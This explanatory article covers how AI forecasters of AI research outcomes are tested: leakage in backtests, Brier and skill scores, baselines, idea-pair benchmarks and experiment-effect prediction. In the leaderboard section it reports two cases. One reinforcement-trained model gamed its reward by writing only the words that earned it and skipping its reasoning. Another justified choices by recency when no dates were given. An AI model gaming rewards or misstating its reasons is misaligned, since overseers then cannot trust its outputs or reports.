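# How to test AI systems that forecast AI progress

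## Forecasts of AI research and how they are scored

AI research advances mostly by experiment. Researchers change how a model learns or runs and measure the result. They now also ask AI systems, usually large language models, to predict these results beforehand, along with broader outcomes such as how a long training run will end, which methods the field will adopt, and when a capability will arrive. An AI system used this way, together with its prompts and tools, is a forecaster, and its predictions can be right by chance.

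A laboratory with 1,000 proposed experiments and enough computing time for 20 might ask a language model which 20 to run. Choosing 20 at random would give the lab a 2% chance of including the best experiment, so even a mediocre forecaster could help. But the lab will never see the results of the other 980, so the forecaster has to be tested on experiments whose results are already available or soon will be.

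Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* that AI agents now propose experiments faster than anyone can run them. They had language models choose 3 of every 16 candidates.

### Five things to forecast

The narrowest question is which of two ideas will work better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked models this about pairs of ideas, such as two jailbreaking methods (ways of getting a model past its safety training). The idea that wins on more benchmarks counts as better.

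Asking which of two ideas is better doesn't show how much better it is, which matters to a lab with 20 slots when one idea offers a large gain and another a sure but tiny one. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) therefore asked for the size of one experiment's effect. In one case, they started with a simple text classifier that had an error of 0.432, and a language model proposed adding a second classifier and averaging the two. The forecaster had to predict the new error, which was 0.361.

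Forecasters can also predict the course of a whole training run, or use small runs to predict the result of a much larger one. They usually forecast the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that researchers can use this loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

The direction of a field is a less precisely defined target for forecasts. It includes which methods researchers will adopt and which topics they will drop, and it depends on fashion and funding as well as on what works.

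The last kind of forecast is the date of a milestone. In METR's August 2025 pilot survey, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, 8 experts and 10 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. A language model can answer the same question, but its answer is harder to score. Wen and colleagues could collect 1,585 test pairs from published papers, whereas the METR question will resolve only once, years after people made their forecasts.

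### What depends on the answers

Experiments and other exploratory work already take most of the money spent on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and other research. They put the share for final runs at 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. Budgets have since grown a good deal. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing of all kinds in 2026.

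Forecasting skill also affects estimates of how fast AI can speed up AI research, because a researcher who can predict a result need not use computing time to get it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose and interpret experiments, and expressed the result as a compute multiplier. A model that reaches a human expert's score with half the computing has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Adding the paper's trend to the AI Futures Model, an existing model of AI timelines, moved that model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn rightly call this a naive extrapolation, since it rests on eight tasks that each ran on a single chip, but it suggests how much a timeline forecast can depend on this kind of measurement.

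Governments and companies are also building forecasts into policy. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a proposal that would require AI providers to estimate when their future systems may exceed the highest risk tier any of their current models has reached. Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for labs to agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss and not to cross a limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour has caught up. A lab under such a limit would want to predict a training run's final loss before starting it.

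### Backtests and live tests

A backtest is a test on past events. The word comes from finance, and *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a historical simulation of an investment strategy. Suppose the strategy is to own a stock whenever its average price over the last 10 days exceeds its average over the last 50. An analyst applies this rule to old prices, day by day, and adds up the profits and losses it would have made. Each simulated decision has an as-of date, and the rule may use only information available by then. For example, a decision as of 3 March 2020 may use prices only up to that day.

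Leakage is any path by which later information gets into a test. Even information from a few minutes later can be enough to distort the result. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a rule that buys a stock for a day after a headline reports good earnings or a better outlook, and bets against it after bad news. When headlines were matched to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). When Wang replayed the headlines by time of publication and let the rule trade at the next market opening, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market had closed, which the date-matched simulation traded on at a closing price set before the news came out.

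A backtest of an AI forecaster works the same way. Its designers might supply papers from before June 2024 and ask about experiments that came out afterwards. But unlike a moving average, a language model may already contain a great deal of information about the later period, because its training data may cover any event before its training cutoff. The published cutoff may also be inaccurate. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that the real cutoffs of 2026 models came three to six months earlier than their vendors stated, while Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that models may have some knowledge from after the stated date.

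In a live test, researchers record the forecaster's answers before the outcome exists, so the forecaster cannot have memorized the outcome. Bailey and colleagues describe an early example from finance, in which two researchers, Leinweber and Sisk, presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on the next six months of data. Live tests often take months or years, and they can't be rerun for newer models. Wang points out that a model released next year can never trade on the days when today's models competed. Most researchers therefore use backtests.

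### The scores

Take N yes-or-no questions. For question i the forecaster states a probability pᵢ, and the outcome oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Three of the usual measures are then:

Accuracy = (number of forecasts on the right side of 0.5) / N

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. The skill score is the share of a simple baseline's error that the forecaster removes.

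Suppose a lab asks a forecaster for the probability that each of three experiments, A, B and C, will beat the lab's current recipe. The forecaster gives 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C, and the baseline is 0.5 for each. Only A succeeds.

| Experiment | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error | Squared error of a constant 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
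| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Average | | | 0.163 | 0.250 |

The skill score is 1 − 0.163/0.250, or about 0.35, which means the forecaster's error is about 35% lower than the baseline's. Its accuracy is two out of three, the same as answering "no" to every question. Accuracy also does not reflect confidence. If the forecaster had given experiment B a 99% chance, its accuracy would be the same, but its Brier score would rise to 0.370 and its skill score would fall to −0.48, well below the 0 earned by a constant forecast of 0.5.

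The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasting the true probabilities gets the best expected score (*LLM-as-a-Prophet*, 2025). If an event has a true probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected squared error is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Only the second term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when p equals q. For an event with a 60% chance, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.24, while a forecast of 1.0 has a worse expected score of 0.40.

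Calibration concerns whether stated probabilities match frequencies. Of all the events to which a forecaster gives about 70%, about 70% should happen. To measure it, one sorts the forecasts into groups by stated probability and averages the gaps:

Calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) × |average forecast in group k − share of group k that happened|

Here nₖ is the number of forecasts in group k. Three forecasts are far too few for this. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being informative, as an example from Paleka and colleagues shows. A conclave has 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about who will be chosen. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is far more useful, but is worse calibrated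 because one in five front-runners won rather than one in ten.

The Brier score does credit the second forecaster, with 0.0085 against 0.0099. An old formula that Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, use on language models shows where the credit comes from:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared version of the calibration gap. Resolution measures how much the frequency of the outcome differs between groups, and uncertainty is the error from always stating the overall frequency. For the second forecaster, the sum is 0.0005 − 0.0019 + 0.0099, so resolution lowers the error by more than miscalibration raises it.

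### Simple baselines

A constant forecast of 0.5 is an easy baseline to beat. Anyone who knows how often such events happen can do better by forecasting that frequency, the base rate, every time. If the base rate is b, this gives an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). In the three-experiment example, b is one third, so the baseline's score drops to 0.222 and the forecaster's skill falls from 35% to 26.5%. This baseline has an unfair advantage because it uses the frequency of the same outcomes it predicts. A fair one would use earlier experiments. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) defines its skill score relative to the base rate.

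Li and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline matters. On prediction-market questions that resolved from mid-2025 onwards, four Claude models of that period had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. That is a skill of 23% to 27% against a constant forecast of 0.5, but 11% to 15% against the base rate, which scored 0.216. A small Qwen model scored 0.234, which is better than the constant forecast but worse than the base rate. A larger model can also score worse than the base rate if it is overconfident. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) reports a test on whether cancer trials would be completed, in which the base rate scored 0.193. A DeepSeek model that answered exactly 0% or 100% for most trials scored 0.223, and a statistical correction of its probabilities lowered its score to 0.148.

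Mixing easy and hard questions also makes forecasters harder to compare. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster that predicts the rare events perfectly but only knows the base rate for the coin flips scores 0.125. One that only knows the base rate for the rare events but cuts its coin-flip error from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better (lower) score of about 0.10. A separate skill score for each kind of question would show which kind each forecaster is good at.

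Forecasts of a number need other baselines. For the next result in a series of experiments, the obvious baseline is the last score. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments and measured the errors relative to each series' usual change from one score to the next. Repeating the last score gave an error of 0.608. Repeating the best score so far gave 0.561, which makes it a harder baseline to beat. They also re-ran 24 experiments nine times each and found that chance variation would leave even an ideal forecaster with an error of at least 0.211.

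Random choice is the weakest baseline for choosing experiments. Wang and colleagues measured how much improvement a lab misses when its 3 picks from 16 candidates don't include the best one. In one set of pretraining experiments, random picks missed an average of 0.0132 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Claude Opus 5 missed 0.0028 without records of past experiments and 0.0007 with them. A decades-old statistical method that averages the results of the most similar past experiments missed 0.0018 using the same records. A lab that had kept its records could therefore have gained most of the advantage over random choice without a language model. On a set of experiments in speeding up a model's output, the statistical method did better than Claude even when Claude had the records.

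For dates and long trends, the usual baseline extends a straight line through past values, often on a logarithmic scale. This can fail badly. The compute multiplier in *TasteVal* doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. Over ten months, the old rate gives growth by a factor of 1.6, and the new rate gives a factor of 10. A forecaster that had said only "faster than before" would have easily beaten the baseline, but only because one trend changed once.

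### How a test misleads

Even a high skill score against a sensible baseline can overstate a forecaster's ability, for three main reasons. The forecaster may have had information from after the forecast date, as it did with the evening headlines. Its builders may have tried many versions, say fifty prompts, and kept the one that did best on those particular questions by chance. Or the questions may be too few or too similar. For example, a hundred questions about the year after an election mostly test one guess about who won it.

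## Predicting which of two research ideas will work

Choosing the better of two ideas is the easiest of these forecasts to test in large numbers, because published papers contain thousands of comparisons with known winners. Wen and colleagues built the first benchmark for this task from conference papers. Each pair of ideas comes from a single paper that reports results for both on at least three shared benchmarks, and the winner is the idea that did better on most of them. A language model extracted the ideas and scores. People then checked every test pair and corrected or removed those where the model had invented a number or misread a measure on which lower is better.

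This gave 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. The test pairs come from papers published after 1 June 2024, later than the stated training cutoff of every model in the study. Stated cutoffs are not always accurate, but if these are, no model had seen the results.

### The system and its results

The forecaster combines a literature search with fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on examples of the task). The search returns 15 papers for each query, all from before June 2024. A language model reads each paper in full, summarizes it in relation to the query and discards irrelevant papers. In a comparison of search methods, GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% with no search, 38.8% with summaries of abstracts and 53.0% with summaries of whole papers.

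Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name the winner, given the research goal, the two ideas and the search results. Its accuracy on the test set rose to 77%, from 51.9% for the untuned model with the best of ten prompts. When they instead fine-tuned the model to write out its reasoning before answering, using examples of its own reasoning, its accuracy was 48%.

They also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Five experts judged the pairs in each of five topics, 45 pairs in all, and spent about nine minutes on each judgement. Their majority votes were right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Even a panel of the best expert on each topic, picked after the answers were known, got 27 right. The experts agreed with their own group's majority 75% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they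 shared a view of what works. Five people flipping coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards it.

The experts did strikingly badly, but the system's lead of seven pairs has a wide margin of error. Comparing the experts' score with the system's 77% would overstate that lead, because the 77% is for the full test set and the system did much worse on these NLP pairs.

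### What counts as chance

Wen and colleagues concluded that untuned models "perform no better than random guessing". Whether that is right depends on how they scored the answers. Language models often favour an idea because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers presented each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted it as correct only if the model picked the right idea both times. Under this strict pair scoring, forecasters that know nothing can get very different scores:

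- One that flips a new coin for each presentation has a ½ × ½ chance of being right both times, so it scores 25%.
- One that always picks the first idea is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 0%.
- One that flips a single coin per pair and ignores the order scores 50%.

A forecaster that can't tell which idea will work, but gives the same answer in both orders on a share c of the pairs, will be right on half of those pairs and score c/2. GPT-4.1's 51.9% is therefore close to chance only if the model almost never changed its answer when the order changed. If it changed its answer on 20 of every 100 pairs, it was right on about 52 of the remaining 80 and wrong on 28. That is 65% accuracy on the pairs where the order made no difference.

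*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used the same scoring on a different set of pairs and also counted how often each model was consistent. The counts are below. Qwen3-8B is a small open model with 8 billion parameters.

| Forecaster | Same answer in both orders | Right in both orders | Chance at that consistency | Right when consistent |
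|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 29.1% | 20.1% | 14.6% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% | 40.7% | 29.7% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5 | 89.0% | 61.1% | 44.5% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 94.4% | 77.1% | 47.2% | 81.7% |

Mule and colleagues take 25% as the chance level and describe the untuned small models as close to it or below it. But when untuned Qwen3 answered consistently, it was right about as often as GPT-5. The 41-point gap between their strict scores comes almost entirely from how often each model changed its answer. This comparison somewhat favors Qwen3, because the few pairs it answered consistently may have been the easy ones. Still, a model with no information would have been right on only half of those pairs.

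A fairer score would give half credit for an inconsistent pair, so that chance is 50% for every forecaster. The four forecasters in the table then score 55.6%, 61.0%, 66.6% and 79.9%. Fine-tuning still raises Qwen3's score by 24 points, down from 57, because much of what the model learned was to stop answering by position.

A language model also computes a probability for each possible answer before it gives one, and averaging these probabilities over the two orders is another way to remove the effect of position. When Mule and colleagues did this, untuned Qwen3 had a Brier score of 0.251, no better than a constant forecast of 0.5, so its slight ability to predict which idea would work did not show in its probabilities. The fine-tuned version scored 0.168, a skill of 33% against the same constant forecast.

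The untuned models in this second test therefore did better than chance, and GPT-4.1's 51.9% in the first doesn't show that it was at chance. Both studies also used models that are now old. Bansal and colleagues found that current untuned models are right 69% to 82% of the time when predicting whether a change to a machine-learning program will help or hurt.

### Pairs from leaderboards

A leaderboard ranks methods by their scores on one benchmark. Mule and colleagues collected 1,918 NLP leaderboards from the website Papers with Code and had a language model describe the method behind each entry, leaving out names, dates and results. They paired methods from the same leaderboard, which produced 11,488 pairs, and set aside 869 of these for testing. Each pair's label records which method scored higher on that leaderboard, so a method can win on one benchmark and lose on another. A majority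 vote over several benchmarks would hide this difference.

After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored 77.1% on the test pairs. GPT-5 scored 61.1% at its highest reasoning setting, and showing it three solved examples did not help. Mule and colleagues also trained versions of Qwen3 by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for right answers and for writing out their reasoning first. These scored 69% to 73%. One learned to skip the reasoning and write only the few words that earned the reward. In another's output, the reason given for a choice was sometimes that an idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

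These results are weaker evidence of forecasting ability than the paper's title suggests. Mule and colleagues grouped the ideas on each leaderboard by year, then assigned 80% of each group to training and 20% to testing. No idea appears in both sets, but both sets cover the same years. For a test pair of question-answering methods from 2020, the training set can contain other 2020 methods from the same leaderboard and the 2022 methods that overtook them. Training on those gives the model information about which kinds of method went on to win, which a forecaster in 2020 would not have had.

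The main test set also leaves out pairs of methods with similar scores. The researchers measured the gap between two methods in standard deviations of the scores on their leaderboard, and kept only pairs with a gap near one, two or three. The fine-tuned model scored 71% on pairs about one standard deviation apart and about 85% on pairs with wider gaps. A lab choosing among its own proposals would probably face many gaps smaller than these.

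Mule and colleagues built a harder test from leaderboards outside NLP, in areas such as speech synthesis and molecular properties. It contains 705 pairs from papers dated 2024 or later. The main trained versions of Qwen3 scored 46% to 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%, so the trained models' lead over GPT-5 shrank from 16 points to at most 3. On these leaderboards, the models gave the same answer in both orders about 80% of the time. Guessing with that consistency would score about 40%, so all the models were only modestly above chance.

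The reason the scores fell so far is unclear, because the subject changed, the papers were newer, the set included close contests, and a different language model wrote the descriptions. Mule and colleagues separately examined the 52 pairs in which every paper dated from 2025 or later. Their best version was right on 30 of them and GPT-5 on 25. This result is encouraging, but 52 pairs are far too few for a firm conclusion.

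They also ran their models, without any further training, on the test set that Wen and colleagues had built. The best version scored 67.5%. Mule and colleagues present this as a 16-point win for a much smaller model over untuned GPT-4.1 with literature search, which scored 51.4%. The more relevant comparison is with the fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which scored 77% on the same test set, almost ten points higher. Still, a small model trained on leaderboards learned something that carried over to pairs from conference papers. It could be knowledge of which ideas work, or a regularity in how researchers publish results, since both sets of pairs come from published work.

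### What the labels measure

Researchers who introduce a method usually report that it beats older ones. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* measured how much of this advantage remains when other people make the comparison. New methods beat older ones in 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%) in the papers that introduced them. In later papers by researchers with no stake in either method, the same new methods won 64.3% of the time. Newer methods were still better on average, but by much less than the papers introducing them implied.

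The bias can arise without dishonesty. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* describes how researchers may search for a dataset where their method does well, report the settings that suit it, or keep adjusting it to the data they use during development. Researchers seldom give the older methods the same attention.

Ideas that fail altogether tend to go unpublished. According to *Position* (2024), which argues for publishing negative results in machine learning, researchers may abandon a method that can't beat the state of the art because they are unlikely to get it published. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) examined abstracts about using machine learning to solve the equations of fluids and similar systems. Of the 232 that mentioned positive or negative results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, and none mentioned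 only negative ones.

This matters for idea pairs because it may allow a forecaster to do well without judging the ideas. Consider the rule "pick the paper's new method". Suppose 60% of test pairs set a paper's own method against an older one and the new method wins 95% of these, about the rate in bioinformatics. If the rule has to guess on the other 40%, its accuracy is:

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

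That would match the fine-tuned GPT-4.1. The 60% is only an illustration, and the descriptions do not mark which method is new, so a model would have to recognize the new one from the content or style. But fine-tuning on 6,000 pairs gives a model many chances to learn to do this.

Wen and colleagues ran stress tests for other shortcuts but did not report a score for this rule among those tests. They usually split the test pairs by a superficial feature and compared the system's accuracy on each part. The system slightly preferred longer descriptions. It held up well when they added the names of famous labs, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the descriptions of losing ideas.

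Wen and colleagues also had a language model look for shortcuts the system might be using. It examined small samples of the ideas that the system had preferred and rejected, and proposed 500 differences between them, of which 289 applied to enough test pairs to be useful. For each difference, they compared the system's accuracy on pairs in which the winning idea had more of the feature with its accuracy on pairs in which the losing idea did. The averages were 81.3% and 68.5%. They regard the system as robust because its accuracy on the second group stayed above 62% for 255 of the 289 features. But the 13-point average gap is large enough to suggest that the system relies on such features to some extent. Some of the features may be legitimate evidence of which idea will work, since a more specialized method may often work better on the task it was designed for.

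One of these features, level of detail, could hint at which method is new, because authors tend to describe their own method at length and older ones briefly. The system scored 77.9% when the winning idea had the more detailed description and 70.6% when the losing idea did, so level of detail alone can't explain its success.

### The replies from recency and unpublished ideas

The recency test checks more directly whether the system simply picks the newer idea. Wen and colleagues split the pairs by whether the newer idea won, the older idea won, or the two had appeared within three months of each other. Accuracy was similar in all three groups, which rules out that shortcut, because a system relying on it would have failed whenever the older idea won.

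A system that scores about equally whether the newer or the older idea won could still be using a subtler shortcut, which is to pick the paper's own method whenever it recognizes one. That method is normally the newest in the paper and rarely loses, so most pairs in which the older idea won probably compare two earlier methods. The system could use some real knowledge of older methods on those pairs and the shortcut on the rest. To check for this, evaluators would have to report accuracy separately for pairs that include the paper's own method, alongside the score of a rule that always picks it.

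There is some indirect evidence against the shortcut. The NLP experts surely knew that new methods usually win in published comparisons, yet they scored no better than chance, so the new method can't have been obvious from the descriptions. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the older GPT-3.5-turbo on the same pairs, it improved only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They argue that a trivial shortcut would have helped it more. That is a fair point about crude cues such as length, but recognizing a method as new takes up-to-date knowledge of the field, and GPT-3.5-turbo's training data ended in September 2021.

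In the leaderboard pairs, the newer idea won in 482 of the 869 test pairs, the older one won in 185, and both dated from the same year in 202. Always picking the newer idea and guessing on the same-year pairs would therefore be right about 67% of the time. That beats GPT-5's strict score of 61.1% and about equals its score with half credit. The fine-tuned Qwen3 did better, at 77.1% overall. It scored 84.9% when the newer idea won, 69.7% when the older one did and 65.4% on same-year pairs. Mule and colleagues reasonably say that the preference for newer ideas reflects real progress in the field. But a lab choosing among this month's proposals can't use that preference, so the 65.4% is a better guide for it than the 77.1%.

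Leaderboards also reduce the advantage of a paper's own method, because the inventors of the competing methods submit many of the entries themselves. But failed ideas that were never submitted are still missing.

Testing on unpublished ideas avoids that filter. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas written by either experts or a language model. Each researcher picked a topic, received a random idea within it, worked on it for about 100 hours and wrote a short paper whatever the result. Another 23 signed up but did not finish, only one of them because of a problem with the idea. Failed ideas therefore had nearly the same chance of appearing in the data as successful ones.

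Wen and colleagues paired 35 of these ideas with existing methods and dropped the ties, leaving 33 pairs. Their system was right on 21 of them, or 63.6%. This result is better evidence than the 77%, because the ideas had not appeared anywhere online and nobody had selected them for success. A system that had only learned to favour new methods would have been wrong whenever the new idea failed.

But the margin of error on 33 pairs is wide. All the ideas were also ways of prompting language models, chosen because one person could test them within three months, so they offer little guidance on new architectures or training methods. Wen and colleagues also do not say how many of the 33 new ideas beat the existing method. If only 12 did, always choosing the existing method would also have scored 63.6%. Such a low number is plausible, because reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues rated the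 effectiveness of the language model's ideas at 6.0 out of 10 before anyone tried them and 4.1 afterwards, while the human ideas stayed at about 4.8.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a way to measure how unpublished failures affect language models in medicine. For each field, researchers would compare the share of positive results in published papers with the true success rate in trial registries, then check whether models make larger errors where the two differ most. AI research has no comparable registries, but a lab's complete log of its experiments could serve the same purpose. The log would also supply pairs of ideas that include the failures and give the new method no built-in advantage.

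## Predicting how much one experiment will change the result

A lab that can run only 20 of 1,000 proposed experiments needs to predict how much each one will help, as well as whether it will. If 400 would improve the result, a perfect forecast of which ones help still leaves 20 candidates for every slot. Ranking experiments by their chance of helping can also favor the wrong one. Suppose one idea is certain to raise a score by 0.1 points, and another has a 20% chance of raising it by 2 points and otherwise does nothing. The second is less likely to help, but its expected gain is 0.4 points, four times that of the first.

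### Small experiments on eight tasks

Bansal and colleagues therefore asked models for numerical predictions. They took eight past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, and started each with a solution that would have ranked near the middle of the field. For each competition, three language models each proposed four changes to this solution and then two further changes to each of the four results. Each model wrote and ran the code for its twelve changes. This produced 288 ideas, of which the researchers dropped 19 because a run failed or a model gave no usable prediction, leaving 269.

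Each forecaster saw the task, the current code and its score, the idea, and the exact edit to the code, then predicted the new score. A change of 0.01 can be large on one task and trivial on another, so the researchers divided every real or predicted change by σ, the standard deviation of the real changes on that task. They then fitted a straight line to the predicted changes as a function of the real changes.

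| Forecaster | R² | Slope | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

R² is the squared correlation between predictions and real changes. It is 1 if the two have an exact linear relation and 0 if they have none. The best model's R² was 0.49, so about half of the variation in outcomes was unexplained. Reasoning helped the stronger models. Opus 5.5 reached only 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting.

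R² varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments but 0.39 on identifying dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 on a table of numerical data to 0.02 on classifying leaves. With only about 34 ideas per task, one or two extreme results can change R² a lot. Still, a lab could not assume that a forecaster with a good average would be any use on its own problem.

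### Why the slopes are below 1

Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes that every model underestimates how much an idea will change the score. When the real change was +2σ, Opus 5.5 had predicted about +1.2σ on average. But even an ideal forecaster would have a slope below 1 on this test, because part of each outcome is unpredictable, and that part tends to be large when the outcome is large.

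Suppose each idea's effect is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance, one predictable and one not. The ideal forecast is the predictable part. Among ideas whose actual effect is +2σ, the forecast averages +1σ, so the slope of forecasts against actual effects is 0.5 even though the forecasts are ideal.

More generally, call a forecaster calibrated if the ideas it puts at +1σ really do average +1σ, and likewise for every other prediction. Its covariance with the outcomes then equals the variance of its predictions, and:

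Slope = covariance / variance of outcomes = variance of predictions / variance of outcomes

R² = covariance² / (variance of predictions × variance of outcomes) = variance of predictions / variance of outcomes

A calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would have a slope of 0.49. Opus 5.5 has a slope of 0.61, so its predictions are too large.

A lab sees the prediction before the result, so it needs the slope of real changes regressed on predictions. This slope equals R² divided by the published slope. For Opus 5.5 it is 0.49/0.61 = 0.80, so when the model predicts a gain of 1σ, the lab should expect about 0.8σ. The other four models have slopes between 0.62 and 0.72, so all five exaggerate changes by this measure.

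### How much of the best idea's gain a forecaster finds

Bansal and colleagues also give a simple rule for interpreting R². If a lab runs the idea that the forecaster ranks highest, it gains on average √R² times as much as it would from the best idea, with both gains measured relative to the average idea.

To derive this, rescale predictions and outcomes so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let r be their correlation, which is √R². If the two follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, then:

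Outcome = r × prediction + noise

The noise averages zero whatever the prediction. If m is the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard bell curve, the top-ranked of n ideas has an expected prediction of m and therefore an expected outcome of r × m. The best idea has an expected outcome of m, so the ratio of the two outcomes is r. Among 100 ideas, m is about 2.5. A forecaster with an R² of 0.49 (r = 0.7) would on average pick an idea about 1.75σ above the mean, while the best idea would be about 2.5σ above it.

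Because the gain depends on the square root of R², weak forecasters are more useful than their R² suggests. Kimi K3's forecasts explain only 13% of the variation, but by this rule its top pick achieves 36% of the best idea's gain. Under the same Gaussian model, a forecaster orders two random ideas correctly with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the square root of R². This probability is 75% when r is 0.7.

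The rule has two weaknesses in practice. First, the real changes in this dataset don't follow a bell curve, because most are close to zero and a few are beyond 3σ. The best idea in a large pool will therefore usually be one of the few that cause a large change. Second, a single R² for all ideas doesn't show whether the forecaster can recognize those few.

The rule also measures gains relative to the average idea, which may lower the score. If the 100 ideas lower the score by 1σ on average, the best one raises it by 1.5σ and the top pick raises it by 0.75σ. The lab then gets half the improvement that the best idea would have given, rather than 70%.

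### Ideas that were meant to fail

Bansal and colleagues asked the model for an improvement in half of the cases. In the other half, they asked for a change that a competent researcher might propose in good faith but that the model predicted would worsen the score. This spread the outcomes more evenly around zero, but it meant that half of the requests were of a kind nobody makes in ordinary use.

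Mixing ideas meant to help with other ideas probably raises R², because R² compares the forecaster's errors with the total spread of outcomes. Suppose the ideas meant to help average 0.5σ above the overall mean and the others 0.5σ below it. This difference contributes 0.25 to a total variance of 1, leaving 0.75 within each half. Opus 5.5 leaves a variance of 0.51 unexplained. If its errors are just as large among the ideas meant to help, its R² there is 1 − 0.51/0.75 = 0.32, and its top pick gives 57% of the best gain instead of 70%. The 0.5σ is only an illustration, but any gap between the two averages would also raise R².

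Mixing ideas meant to improve the score with ideas meant to worsen it also makes it easier to guess whether an idea will improve the score. Averaged over the three models that proposed ideas, 67% of the ideas meant to improve the score did so, and 81% of those meant to worsen it did not improve it. A forecaster that could tell only which kind of idea it was given would be right about 74% of the time. It would be more accurate than GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 and nearly as accurate as GPT-6 Astra.

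On the other hand, some of the ideas meant to fail may be unusually hard to predict, because they had to look reasonable. For example, GPT-6 Astra suggested a tenfold increase in a penalty that keeps the classifier simple in the dog-breed task. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29σ, but it rose by 1.00σ. The dataset is public, so anyone can calculate R² for only the ideas meant to help. That figure would be a better guide for a lab than 0.49.

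### TasteVal

Predicting results is useful mainly because it helps a researcher choose which experiments to run. Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to measure how well a model makes that choice, separately from how well it programs. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words and interprets the results, but can't write or run experiment code. A second model, the Coder, runs each experiment and reports what happened without offering advice. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and two other models check that the Researcher and the Coder don't do each other's jobs.

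Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret, but they include selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning models. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip.

They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and budget but no AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the reference.

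Jaffe and Sherburn calculate the compute multiplier by taking the worse of the expert's and the model's final scores and comparing how much compute each used to reach it. They average the ratios over six attempts per task and then over tasks. The interval around Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 is wide because multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. On average, Opus 5.5 needed much less compute than the experts to reach the same score, but its final scores were only 14% higher than theirs, measured from a weak starting solution.

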